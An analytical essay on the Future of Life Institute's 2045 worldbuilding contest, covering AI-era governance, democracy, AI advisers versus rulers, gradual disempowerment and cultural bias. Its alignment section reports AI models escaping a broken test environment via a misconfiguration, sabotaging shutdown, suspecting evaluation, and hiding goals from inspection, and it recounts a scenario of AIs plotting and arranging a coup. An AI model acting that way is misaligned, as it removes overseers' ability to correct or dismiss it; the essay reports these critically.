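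People can also influence the outcomes they bet on. Goodell and Ugalde, in *How Markets Price Reality*, treat prediction markets as a governance challenge partly because these markets attach financial incentives to public processes. Under futarchy, an official who can delay a vaccination programme could first bet that life expectancy will fall short of forecasts, then delay the programme. Any index also leaves something out, so a law might raise the average while ruining a small minority. The requirement to respect rights is supposed to prevent this, so courts or a similar body still have to decide what the rights are.

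In *Issues with Futarchy*, Vaintrob (2021) advised effective altruists not to spend resources promoting futarchy. Wagner disagreed. He called experiments with futarchy, liquid democracy and similar institutions an underrated approach when he announced the interviews in *FLI podcast series Imagine A World*. But he told Riesen that nobody had really tried ideas like these yet and that they had many problems to work out.

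In a liquid democracy, a nurse could lend her vote on health policy to a doctor, who passes it on with his own to an epidemiologist, who then casts three votes. In most versions the nurse can take her vote back at any time, so she can change who represents her without waiting for an election. The risk is that a few famous people collect millions of votes. Secrecy is another difficulty, because the nurse can only check how the epidemiologist voted if those votes are public, and that also lets anyone trying to bribe or threaten the epidemiologist check.

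*AI for the People* departs furthest from the definition of liberal democracy because its version of the US and the UK fills lawmaking panels by lot. The panels hear expert witnesses, as a Senate committee does, and then decide. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* interview, Bornfree compared this method, called sortition, to jury service and said that the ancient Athenians would have considered elected representatives oligarchical. Athens did not rely only on lots, though, since it elected its generals and any citizen could vote in the assembly.

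The case for sortition is that a panel resembles the public, including people who would never run for office. Larger panels tend to resemble it more closely. If half the population are women, about 96% of random panels of 100 people will have between 40 and 60 women, while a panel of 12 will have between 3 and 9 about as often. A group making up 2% of the population will have nobody on the larger panel about 13% of the time. These figures assume that everyone who is picked serves. Bornfree said that political work is not for everyone, but if uninterested people can decline, the panel will overrepresent people who like politics.

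Riesen raised an old objection: most people know very little about subjects like monetary policy. Plato similarly thought that shipbuilding should be left to shipbuilders. Bornfree answered that there may be one best way to build a ship, but political questions have no single best answer for an expert to know, and people learn to govern by doing it. This answer works well for questions about what a society should value, but less well for the many decisions that depend partly on facts, such as whether a bank will fail next month. Whoever chooses the witnesses on those factual questions will have a good deal of power, and Riesen suggested that AI might help select the information.

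### Leaving instead of voting

Wagner liked another way of giving people a say, which is to let them move. A charter city has special permission to write many of its own laws, whereas an ordinary special economic zone mostly offers things like tax breaks. His example was Próspera in Honduras, which remains under the national constitution but aims to have its own civil code, business regulation and land use rules.

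In Wagner's affinity cities, people with a shared religion, hobby or subculture take over a small town without changing its legal status. They use assurance contracts, which are pledges to move that become binding only once enough people have made them. Wagner thought this was very democratic in its way, because people can choose a society instead of fighting over what it should be like. Riesen asked about a child who grows up in a surfing town but hates the water, and Oatley agreed that family ties could make leaving hard.

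Próspera also shows how much such a city depends on its host country. Honduras's congress voted to repeal the law behind these zones in April 2022, the month entrants submitted their worlds, and the country's supreme court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024.

In *Digital Nations*, a state doesn't need territory. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Whitaker described how the UN recognises Tonga as a digital state after rising seas force most of its people to leave. Tonga can issue passports and have its own currency. Other online communities ask for the same status, and by 2045 a person can belong to several. People register or apply to join, and they can leave fairly easily because membership doesn't tie them to a place. Within a year of the contest results, Tuvalu announced a real plan to become the first digital nation and began making a digital copy of its land.

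An organisation that people can easily leave has less need for elections. Few people mind that a gym's members can't vote out the manager, but a gym can't imprison them or take their property as a state can. A digital nation without police has to rely on the governments of the places where its members live, so those governments still matter most for people's rights. If a digital nation gains real power over its members, it can also make leaving harder, and its members will then want a vote.

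### Three versions of China

Wood and Wagner answered the same prompt about who holds power in China, and they gave it very different futures.

In Wood's scenario, China's leaders put off multi-party politics because they see voters as fickle and easily misled. After AI starts checking facts in real time and online debate visibly improves, the leaders lose their fear and accept fuller democratic reforms by the mid-2030s.

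In Wagner's version, a government campaign in 2024 encourages local officials to automate administration. The campaign succeeds, and the provinces gain much more freedom to experiment. The National People's Congress mostly analyses policies with AI, while the Central Committee, now made up largely of provincial governors, is the highest governing body. China becomes more competent and less centralised, but Wagner's account of its institutions includes no contested national elections. His entry still shared second prize, so the judges evidently did not require China to become a democracy.

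AI 2027 (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, reaches democracy by a stranger route. In its "slowdown" ending, an American company catches its AI plotting, shuts it down and builds safer systems, which answer to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. Around 2030, protests for democracy spread through China. The Communist Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections. The American and Chinese AIs had planned this for years. Countries then join a federal world government that carries UN branding but is plainly controlled by the US.

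China therefore holds elections, but after a coup arranged by machines and in a world where a small American committee has most of the power. *AI 2027* presents this as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from a bad starting point, not as a happy ending. A note adds that the ending is not a recommendation and that its writers disagree with many of the choices in it. *Introducing AI 2027* warns more generally that even if the AI is aligned, power by default ends up with a double-digit number of people. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the scenario's sequel, summed up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Even so, MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* described the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

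### Wealth, information and the record so far

Wood's hopes for China are a version of an older argument that economic growth gives people the education and security to demand a say in government, and that better information lets them use that say sensibly. Rulers would then have less reason to refuse and find it harder to do so.

Richer countries are more often democracies, as the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset pointed out in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), but researchers disagree about why. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 dictatorships fell at all levels of income, but rich democracies almost never collapsed, which suggests that wealth protects democracy more than it creates it. *Endogenous Democratization* (Boix and Stokes, 2003) used data going back to the nineteenth century and concluded that growth also makes transitions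 to democracy more likely. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) compared countries with their own past and found that the link between income and democracy disappeared. It suggested that differences far back in countries' histories had made some of them both rich and democratic.

So an author has decent grounds for expecting a rich democracy to survive, but much weaker grounds for expecting China to become democratic as it gets richer. Singapore has been rich for decades, and one party has governed it since 1959. All of this research also comes from economies that got rich through people's work, and an economy run by AI may get rich without it.

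Recent figures don't show that the rise Wood describes has begun. His starting figure of 6.4% was realistic, since it was the EIU's figure for 2021. The EIU put the share at 6.6% for 2024, after France and South Korea had dropped out of the top category. In its *Democracy Report 2025*, V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024. Autocracies were in the majority for the first time in over twenty years, and 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. These figures don't rule out a surge in the 2030s, but something would have to cause it.

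It is doubtful that better information would lead China's leaders to allow elections. Wood assumed that they withhold elections because they think voters would choose badly. If they are instead worried about being voted out, they would have more to fear from a well-informed public than from a gullible one.

Autocrats also have an information problem, because subordinates hide bad news from them. Elections and a free press help solve this problem, but AI might solve it without either. *Possible worlds after prediction take off* considers a future with widespread AI forecasting. In that future, authoritarian regimes may have an advantage for a while because of political turmoil in democracies, especially those with diverse populations. Political institutions grow more alike over time, but they don't necessarily become liberal democracies.

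Wood's own entry contains a better mechanism, the D90 club. A country that wants trade and influence has a reason to meet the club's conditions, whatever its leaders think of voters. Something like this helped in eastern Europe, where governments reformed courts and protected minorities to join the EU. The EU had much less leverage over them once they had joined. Hungary joined in 2004, and Viktor Orbán's governments later weakened its courts and press for years while the other members struggled to stop them.

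### Rulers who need neither workers nor soldiers

Drago and Carvalho's argument about redistribution applies to rights as well, since rulers concede votes and legal protections to people whose work and taxes they need.

AI could also remove a check on rulers that has mattered in many revolutions, the chance that soldiers may refuse to shoot. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day. A ruler with loyal drones would not have that problem. AI 2027 warns that once an AI-run army is stronger than the human one, power belongs to whoever controls the AI army. It adds that such a ruler might keep up the appearance of democracy, using AI to fake election results or to manipulate opinion so well that faking them is unnecessary.

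In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, China becomes democratic because the Party's AI is disloyal. The AI sides with the protesters, as Romanian soldiers did in 1989. If it had obeyed its owners, which is the goal of most alignment research, the protests would presumably have failed.

Oil states offer the closest evidence of what happens when a state doesn't need human police or soldiers. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over a longer period and disputed that oil was the cause. Even the richest oil state still needs human police and soldiers, so this evidence can't settle the question.

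None of this makes dictatorship inevitable. AI systems could be built to obey the law rather than any one person, refuse to help with coups, and keep logs of their use that many people can read. But people have to insist on these safeguards while power is still fairly widely spread.

### Hoping for democracy

An author can fairly reply that this criticism mistakes a wish for a forecast. The Future of Life Institute asked for aspirational worlds rather than predictions, and most entrants presumably wanted to live in a democracy. Wagner warned readers not to take his story as a sign that everything would be fine.

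The prompts also steered writers toward liberal democracy. Two of them concerned the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Article 21 includes genuine, periodic elections with a secret vote. Anybody who chose China for the second of these prompts more or less had to consider whether it would hold such elections. Article 21 is awkward for *AI for the People*, since it gives everyone a right to take part in government directly or through "freely chosen representatives", and nobody chooses the members of a random panel. People also dispute whether that right reflects specifically Western values.

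The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, describes what the team thinks should happen, including the US and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan relies on a verified deal between the two countries, much more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. Such a deal doesn't require the two countries to have similar governments, just as Cold War arms control didn't. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good" to people who probably wouldn't listen.

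This is a good defence of democracy as the goal, but it doesn't excuse a weak account of how the world gets there, because FLI wanted the worlds to be plausible as well as desirable. Plausibility also depends on timing. The reforms in Wood's China come in the mid-2030s, so Chinese citizens have to win them before AGI makes their work unnecessary, which is the same deadline as for his dividend.

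## AI systems that advise, administer and rule

By 2045 everyone in Wood's world lives in a full democracy, and everyone over ten spends 72 days a year in lessons that the AGI set up. Voters can elect whoever they like, but that choice matters less if the people they elect can't overrule the AGI.

AI systems in these stories have one of three roles, depending on who can overrule whom. An adviser makes recommendations that people can ignore. An administrator makes decisions, but people appointed it and can remove it, as a town council can sack its manager. A ruler makes decisions, and nobody can remove it. It may be kind and let people do almost anything they want, but they still need its permission.

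The difference between an AI administrator and an AI ruler is whether people can dismiss it in practice. If the hospitals, the power grid and the courts would all stop without the system, a legal right to dismiss it gives people little control over it.

### From advisers to a pony princess

| World | What its most capable AI does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| *Computing Counsel* | Advises each person, as part of a small team | The person |
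| *Crossing Points* | Predicts the effects of policies | Officials, under UN regulation |
| *Hall of Mirrors* | Makes music and writes books in quarantine | Its keepers |
| *Peace Through Prophecy* | Supports human institutions | Legislators and betting markets |
| *AI for the People* | Supports human institutions | Citizens' panels |
| *Digital Nations* | Supports human institutions | Online communities and the remaining states |
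| *Core Central* | Helps to run every government | Governments in law, perhaps the AI in practice |
| *To Light* | Reconciles everyone's wishes | Hard to say, since AI and human control merge |

Only the last two come close to letting an AI govern. The more common assumption in the eight worlds is that AI gives very good advice and people stay in charge.

Of the entries, *Computing Counsel* comes closest to having AIs that only advise. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Mark L said that humans aren't needed for most intellectual work in this world, but that every group of AIs forms around a person who is "still at the helm". The AIs also replace the web by collecting facts and writing a page for each person who wants to learn about a subject. Riesen asked how anyone would know that a page was slightly wrong when there was nothing to compare it with. Mark L had not tried to solve this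 in the entry, but he suggested giving parts of the system competing incentives, so that a sceptical part has a reason to report an enthusiastic part's mistakes. This would probably catch many errors, but it would not help much with errors that all the parts share. A person can also reject a recommendation far more easily than the account of the world that comes with it.

Wood's scenario shows how an adviser can gain power without any change in its formal role. The EU sets up a "house of AI" to review legislation. Politicians propose a law, the AI suggests amendments and explains them in detail, and the politicians decide. Over the years they accept its judgement more and more often, though "never uncritically". This is reasonable if the advice is good. But a politician who rejects the advice and turns out to be wrong has to explain herself, while one who accepts it can blame the machine.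 After twenty years, there may be few people left who could draft a complicated law without the AI.

In *Crossing Points*, high costs keep AGI out of people's homes. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Riesen described AGIs that a UN consortium heavily regulates and that US and EU officials consult about the likely results of their policies. Most people know about these AGIs but encounter them only in defined settings, with what the FLI podcast series *Imagine A World* calls an "oracle" atmosphere. However, the governments and companies that can afford AGI already have the most power, and it may not stay expensive. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

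In *Core Central*, governments adopt an AI administrator because it makes their people better off, and their neighbours' leaders then find it hard to refuse. By 2043 every government has it, and in 2045 the countries are about to vote on merging into one. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Burden said he still wasn't sure how he felt about the difference in power between countries that join and countries that don't. He had also assumed that people could opt out of data collection, though those who opt in might get more benefits. Some people in the story want to keep weaker, local AI systems, and he left them as a problem to deal with later.

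A country could presumably leave Core Central, but it would fall behind all the others. After a merger, no outside country would be left to show what life is like without the system. Burden raised the danger of totalitarianism himself, and hoped that people and the AI would keep each other in check. The main check is the Preservation and Alignment Organization, in which about 10,000 people and various parts of the AI look for any branch of the system that has drifted from its purpose. Core Central would then remove that branch. Riesen described this watchdog as the first social institution that AI created, so although it might work well against a faulty branch, it is poor protection against a fault in Core Central itself.

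Burden's reason for having one system was that two very powerful AGIs with slightly different ideas about how to help humanity might end up fighting over it. That is a serious worry, but having only one system leaves no independent system to notice when it goes wrong.

None of the eight worlds goes as far as "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a *My Little Pony* fan novel by the pseudonymous writer Iceman that is well known on LessWrong. A games company builds an AI called Celestia to run an online pony world and satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". Celestia soon becomes far more capable than anybody on Earth. She isn't allowed to move a person's mind into her world without that person's agreement, but she knows exactly what to say to each of them, and nearly everyone eventually agrees. She needs their consent only once, before they enter, and no one can later remove her or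 choose a life without ponies. The residents are happy. Readers still disagree about whether this is a utopia or a horror story, partly because Celestia really does ask for consent.

Yass tried to avoid having a ruler by merging the AI with the people it serves. He told the Future of Life Institute that if an AI with full control really has human interests at heart, it "hands the control right back". People in *To Light* can refuse even the life-saving pill and live in low-tech communities, and nobody pressures them. This arrangement is generous, but people who are free to live apart from the AI still can't dismiss it. The AI hands control back because it wants to, and nobody could force it to.

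### Seventy-two days a year

The compulsory training in Wood's story takes at least seven hours a day, or 504 hours a year. Asimov knows four reasons for it:

- People who stay away or do badly gradually lose privileges.
- The lessons are so absorbing that everyone looks forward to them.
- They teach survival skills in case the AGI ever stops working.
- The AGI supposedly learns from human reactions what it can't experience itself, although Asimov isn't sure he believes this.

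In Wood's timeline, only 0.1% of the world's people consider themselves opposed to AGI in 2038. The training appears under 2039, so this figure doesn't show how many people object to it. In a world of nine billion, 0.1% is also nine million people, and none of them appears in the story.

People have consented to this system only if they can refuse with bearable consequences and know what they are agreeing to. It's unclear whether the consequences stay bearable, because the privileges keep shrinking and Wood didn't say where that stops. The penalties are mild at first, and somebody who has a distracted day can make up for it with up to two extra hours in the evening. The first two reasons are also hard to reconcile, because penalties would be unnecessary if everybody loved the lessons. Asimov doubts the fourth reason, so he isn't sure what the training is for.

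The training could instead be good government. Governments already compel people to pay taxes, serve on juries and go to school, and a society that depends on a single system has a strong interest in citizens who can still light a fire and cook a meal without it. If a parliament had passed the training law and could repeal it, the training would be a demanding but ordinary public duty. But in the timeline, the AGI establishes the training for all citizens. Wood wrote elsewhere in the entry that local political leaders decide what the AGI does in their part of the world. So either every government on Earth chose the same 72 days, or the AGI imposed them without consulting those governments.

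The third possibility is paternalism, which the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), defined roughly as interfering with people's liberty for their own good. The training fits this definition insofar as it keeps people sharp and busy when almost nobody has a job, but not insofar as its purpose is to protect society or to teach the AGI something.

As written, the training looks most like fairly gentle paternalism. If another scene showed Portugal voting to cut the training to 20 days against the AGI's advice, and the AGI complying, the training would be a public policy and the AGI would be an administrator. A character who had refused the training for ten years would also help by showing readers how far the penalties go.

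More evidence that people are content would do little to show whether Wood's AGI is doing a good job. A tutor that teaches everyone from the age of three has a lot of influence over what they think of it. The AGI also improves itself in 2038 until humans can no longer understand it, and then supplies the educational material that explains its ideas to them. Voters judging its performance would have to rely largely on what it had taught them.

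### Aligned, still aligned, and visibly so

All of these arrangements require that somebody has aligned the AI, that it stays aligned while it learns and improves, and that its overseers can tell if it doesn't.

People can stop listening to an AI adviser that goes wrong, as long as they notice. To stop relying on an AI administrator, they also need to be able to run things without it. If an AI ruler goes wrong, noticing doesn't help because people can't overrule it, so it has to be right at the start and stay right forever.

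Forever is a demanding standard. Suppose a ruling AI has a 1% chance each year of going permanently wrong. The chance that it lasts a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the risk is 0.1% a year, it has about a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and many characters in these worlds expect to be around for that. (The risk might fall over time as the system learned to find its own faults, so the numbers only illustrate how small it would have to be.)

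The contestants knew that alignment was difficult, and several admitted they had not solved it. The Core Central team relied on "intent analysis", which examines how an AI plans to reach its goal. Burden illustrated the need for it with a story about a copyright system that tries to protect musicians by wiping decades of music from people's memories. He conceded that a system might deceive itself about what it intended.

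In *Computing Counsel*, early engineers give AI systems an urge to destroy themselves that takes over if they misbehave. Mark L said repeatedly that nobody should try this. His later advisers each contain several competing subsystems, and the advisers also punish one another for misbehaviour, but he had no good answer for how to stop one subsystem from taking over the rest. Vassar, who was more pessimistic, told the Future of Life Institute that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it does in *Hall of Mirrors* and for people to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. His characters survive by confining their one AGI so strictly that its keepers monitor people who have only heard its music.

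*To Light* has the most developed account of how the world survives the development of AGI. Researchers learn to decode the form in which an AI stores its knowledge. They can then ask it questions that it can't distinguish from its own thinking, so it has no reason to lie. They ask what it expects to happen if they release it, such as whether anything like humans would be walking around in an earthlike place a century after it got free access to the internet. If it expects not, the researchers take this result to world leaders, who are frightened enough to stop racing and form a global alliance to build AGI safely.

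While the entry was still a finalist, Yass posted an appendix on the EA Forum (2022) setting out his doubts about it. He wrote that the method was "not a reliable test for alignment", and that his entry had accidentally implied it was until he corrected it. An AI that expected an inspection might display a harmless set of beliefs and hide its real goal, and he didn't know how to prevent this. The questions are also crude; an answer that human bodies will no longer exist, for example, could mean that people are extinct or that they have chosen different bodies.

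Yass thought the tests would be worthwhile anyway, because they only need to produce a clear warning some of the time. This is a good reason to use them for warnings, since a frightening result justifies caution even if a reassuring one proves little. But after a warning, the alliance still has to build an AI that it can trust with enormous power. To know that it has succeeded, it needs a reassuring result it can rely on, which Yass didn't claim his tests could provide.

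His worry about inspection has since become more practical. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model sometimes said during evaluations that it suspected it was being tested.

Two test results from 2024 and 2025 show how real systems have fallen short of the reliability these stories need. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes a hacking test in which the o1 model had to break into a program and read a hidden piece of text. The program had failed to start, so the task was impossible as set. The model scanned the network and found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the software running the test. It then started a new copy of the broken program with a command that printed the hidden text, which OpenAI described as an unexpected way to achieve the goal.

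Palisade Research, an AI risk nonprofit, tested something closer to dismissal in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Its researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow it. That rate would be too high for an AI administrator, because people can only revoke its mandate if it lets them do so every time.

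Neither result shows the problem is unsolvable. Both come from artificial tests of models that have since been replaced, and most of the stories leave well over a decade for progress. Even so, the results make it hard to accept stories that take a trustworthy AI administrator for granted.

### Losing control without a coup

Suppose that every AI system does exactly what its owner or user wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could still lose control of their future. Their argument goes roughly like this:

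1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, artists and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Companies and states that keep people in those roles fall behind competitors that don't, so each of them hands more decisions to AI, even if its leaders would prefer not to.
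4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and they increasingly pursue things like growth or security for their own sake.
5. The changes reinforce each other. Companies that don't need workers lobby governments that don't need taxpayers, for example, while AI-made media help everyone get used to the result.
6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

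This can happen without any AI rebelling or anyone planning it. The earlier worries were about owners who don't need workers and rulers who don't need soldiers, and this argument extends them to institutions in general. Competition causes much of it. *Core Central* is a good example, because its countries adopt the system one after another, each for a sensible reason.

If everyone had loyal AI advisers as good as those in *Computing Counsel*, they would hear early that their influence was shrinking and get help organising against it. This would probably help, especially if the advisers could negotiate and verify agreements on their users' behalf. But a warning alone is not enough to get anyone out of a race. A finance minister may understand that her country is handing too much to AI and still not want to be the only one to stop.

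Another reply is that the law can reserve certain decisions for people, however inefficient that is. Countries already put up with slow trials and expensive elections because they value what these protect. But countries have to keep such laws for decades while rivals gain from dropping them. Wood's D90 could help, because it uses sanctions against anyone who breaks the common rules.

A single world system would remove the competition, so people could keep as many decisions as they liked without falling behind a rival. But if that system is an AI like Core Central, people are relying on something they may no longer be able to remove. A single system makes a gradual loss of control less likely than many competing systems do, but it makes a mistake in alignment more dangerous. The middle course is probably a set of separate AI systems under a treaty that people can enforce, which is harder to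 arrange than either extreme and takes longer to explain in a contest entry.

The residents of Celestia's world have almost no influence but get nearly everything they value, because Celestia has a fixed goal of satisfying them. The institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe have no such goal. They treated people well because they needed them. Once they no longer did, people who had lost influence could not count on their lives staying good.

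Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have. In Wood's EU, this could be measured by how often politicians reject the AI's amendments, but a falling rate could mean either that the advice has improved or that politicians have stopped checking it. Airports test whether screeners are still paying attention after thousands of harmless bags by occasionally projecting a fake weapon onto the X-ray screen. A parliament could similarly include an occasional bad amendment among the good ones and count how many members vote for it.

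## Western settings and the values of other cultures

An AI adviser needs some idea of what is good for the person it advises. Suppose a young woman in Jakarta asks an AI whether to take a job in Toronto or stay near her ageing parents. One adviser might help her work out what she really wants, while another might start with what she owes her family and treat her ambitions as one consideration among several. Both could be honest, well informed and aligned in the usual sense and still give her different advice.

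Critics who call AI futures "Western" can mean that the stories are set in Europe, North America or Australasia, that their authors come from there, or that the stories assume an idea of the good life that is most common there. These complaints are separate, because a story set in Lagos, or written by someone born there, can still treat individual choice, long life and self-improvement as the whole of a good life. An author can easily change a story's setting, but presenting a different idea of the good life usually requires a different plot.

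### Where the stories take place

FLI let entrants set their two day-in-the-life stories anywhere in the world. The table lists four of these stories alongside two African futures from outside the contest. MIT's *Similarity the Future of African Innovation* (2025) is a hopeful essay about a technology that transforms the continent. In *Growing Dreams*, the Kenyan writer George Wekesa imagined the first days of 2045 in a Nairobi slum.

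| Story | Setting | Who it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Wood's "Asimov" | No country named | A young man in compulsory training |
| Wood's "Patricia" | No country named | A golfer on her 115th birthday |
| *Crossing Points*, health story | Indonesia | A grandfather whose software can't follow his dialect |
| *Crossing Points*, robot story | A house with plants growing in the attic | A household with little left to do but delegate |
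| MIT's essay | Near Arusha, Tanzania | Amina, an unemployed servant with two sons |
| Wekesa's story | Kibera, Nairobi | A fifteen-year-old who loses a job |

Wood's stories don't say which country they are set in, and they mention Cambridge and Lagos only as the two ends of a journey. Their details still suggest a Western setting. The characters are called Asimov, Angela, Byron, Patricia and James, and Patricia's family treats her to simulations of Glenn Miller, Bill Haley and Tom Jones. Most readers will assume, without noticing, that she lives in Britain or North America.

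Setting affects which problems an author thinks of. Wekesa's narrator refuses to bribe two men from the electric company, and soon afterwards is out of work and has been beaten. None of the 14 prompts from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) concerned corruption. In FLI's *What if we developed digital nations untethered to geography?*, Kamande talked about two lakes in Kenya's Rift Valley that may be merging, and about countries that depend on rain to feed themselves. Her team's timeline includes open borders for trade within parts of Africa and a Congo free of extreme poverty in the late 2030s. An author in California would probably not have put those things on a timeline, though they might well have wanted them too.

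The contest also directed all entrants' attention to the same few places. The prompts listed in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* cover national decision-making in the US, the EU and China, then human rights in the US and in "a second country of your choice". An entrant in Nairobi who wanted to write about human rights in Kenya therefore had to write about them in the US too. Asking about the US, the EU and China is reasonable in a contest about AGI, since they have most of the computing power and money. The rights prompts are harder to defend, because FLI could have let entrants choose both countries.

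### Who wrote them

The entrants were more varied than the complaint suggests. The 352 people came from 44 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute. The total isn't broken down by country, so three countries could in principle account for 311 of them. The team in The Millennium Project's *2045 World Build Contest* (2022) included the chairs of its Bolivian and Venezuelan branches and made its video in English and Spanish.

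First prize went to Yass in Auckland, which suggests that the writers were not all American. But his win is weak evidence of a different outlook, because New Zealand is also a rich, mostly English-speaking democracy and Yass's background is in analytic philosophy, the main school of academic philosophy in Britain and the US.

The entry people cite most often here is *Digital Nations*, which Wagner described in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding* as coming from "a Kenyan team". Whitaker told the Future of Life Institute that he had arrived in Kenya in 2014, and Findley had moved back to the UK by the time of the interview. The two had worked on the world for a long time before they felt that "something was clearly missing" and, wanting a less Western-centred view, brought in Kamande, who runs a company in Kenya that makes science kits for children. Whitaker said that even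 people who lived there found it very hard to identify events that mattered a great deal but that outsiders would overlook.

The Indonesian story in *Crossing Points* came from Hanschke, who is half Indonesian, grew up partly in Germany and has also lived in Cameroon and Italy. Namgyal and Hanschke wrote that the team argued at length over the question "For whom will the future be hopeful in 2045?" before imagining any particular world. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hanschke repeated Namgyal's remark that diversity in AI often means getting different people to be "more like us", when it could mean learning to be more like them.

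Authorship matters most when a story is about people who had no part in writing it. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two 2024 essays by heads of AI companies, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett argues that people suffering from disease, poverty and dictatorship in the developing world feature prominently in both essays as beneficiaries but have no part in defining the future that is supposed to benefit them. This is an interpretation rather than a measurement, and neither essay is a story, but readers can easily check fiction for the same pattern. On the first page of MIT's essay, Amina's children pretend not to be hungry, and the technology is going to change their future. The other main character, Kofi, is a "young world modeler", so at least one African in the essay seems to do more with the technology than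 receive it. Brookings' *Shaping Africa's inclusive and trustworthy digital future* makes the same distinction when it calls for Africa to move from user to creator of technology.

An essay about the future that ignored the poor would deserve harsher criticism than one that treated them only as beneficiaries. A child who doesn't get malaria is better off no matter who first imagined the vaccine. Being only a beneficiary becomes a serious problem when the recipients would have chosen something else, or when the giver can withdraw the help.

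Decolonial critics think this happens often. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac use the word "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. Their examples include companies that test systems on people in countries with weak legal protection, and low-paid workers who label the data AI systems learn from. Abeba Birhane, in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), argues that Western technology firms describe their projects in Africa as help while collecting data and crowding out local products. As one remedy, Mohamed and colleagues propose "reverse tutelage", in which the powerful learn from people at the margins. Namgyal's remark makes much the same point.

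An author describing a good AI future should say who owns the data centres as well as who gets the medicine. Hardly any of the stories do this for poor countries, though *Digital Nations* at least has African economies growing through trade with each other.

### Four hopes

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, have done the most systematic work on what people hope for from it. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), they sorted 300 works, mostly from the English-speaking West, and found four main hopes, each with a matching fear:

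| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Losing one's humanity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Becoming obsolete |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils desires | People no longer needing each other |
| Dominance: power over others | The machines rising up |

Wood's 2045 fulfills the first three hopes almost completely. Very few people die, hardly anyone needs a job, and a tireless coach keeps everybody interested. The fourth hope is mostly missing from the contest entries, as expected, since the rules excluded major wars. So the hopes in community-written good futures come largely from the set that Cave and Dihal found in Western fiction.

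That doesn't prove that the hopes are only Western, since Cave and Dihal had looked mainly at Western works. They later edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection about how people in places such as Japan, China, India, Africa and Latin America think about intelligent machines. In one chapter, Rachel Adams approaches AI through the *ogbanje*, a spirit child in Igbo belief who repeatedly dies and is born again to the same mother. These returns torment the family, and relatives go to great lengths to make the child stay alive or stop coming back. Someone raised on those stories might not welcome a being that can die and return at will.

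The contest worlds vary in what they treat as a good life, but only within a fairly narrow range. In *Crossing Points*, people use an AI tutor called SkillJump to learn whatever will bring them closer to their goals, though Hanschke said that free time for other people was just as important. According to a summary by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, people in *To Light* are happy in small groups with similar interests. These futures are sociable, but nearly all the relationships in them are ones people choose, such as friendships based on shared interests, rather than ones they are born into, such as family.

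*Digital Nations* goes furthest in defending its values, by imagining an experiment that tests them. Engineers bring up humanlike AI systems in nurseries, and those raised under strict control turn out stunted or even suicidal, while those raised with freedom and open argument turn out healthy. Riesen asked what would follow if the strict upbringing had worked better. Whitaker said he was open to correction but found that hard to believe, and that he would not want to live in a world that made people happy by taking away their choices. Kamande also preferred a setting where people can disagree safely, since a "my way or the highway" approach breeds resentment. The world most concerned with escaping a Western viewpoint thus has a thoroughly liberal theory of education, and one of its strongest advocates works with children in Kenya.

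Some ideas did come from outside the West. In *Crossing Points*, many democracies adopt a trust index loosely based on China's social credit system, and it makes people less isolated. Czech, who spent two years in Japan learning to make Noh theatre masks, drew on how Japan preserves its crafts when the team imagined handmade work regaining its value.

Wood tends to treat other values as fears that evidence will remove. Wood's "naturality advocates" oppose life extension until they see the results, and China's leaders distrust elections until AI improves public debate. Some people do drop an objection once they see that something works. But a person who thinks people have a duty to make way for the next generation won't change her mind just because the treatment is safe.

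Wood's D16, the club of sixteen democracies, also revises the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to add "transhuman rights", and the D40 agrees on the new version in 2030. In 1948, 48 countries voted for the original, none voted against and eight abstained, when much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. Critics already find that original group of countries too narrow, and Wood's declaration would start with a smaller and richer one.

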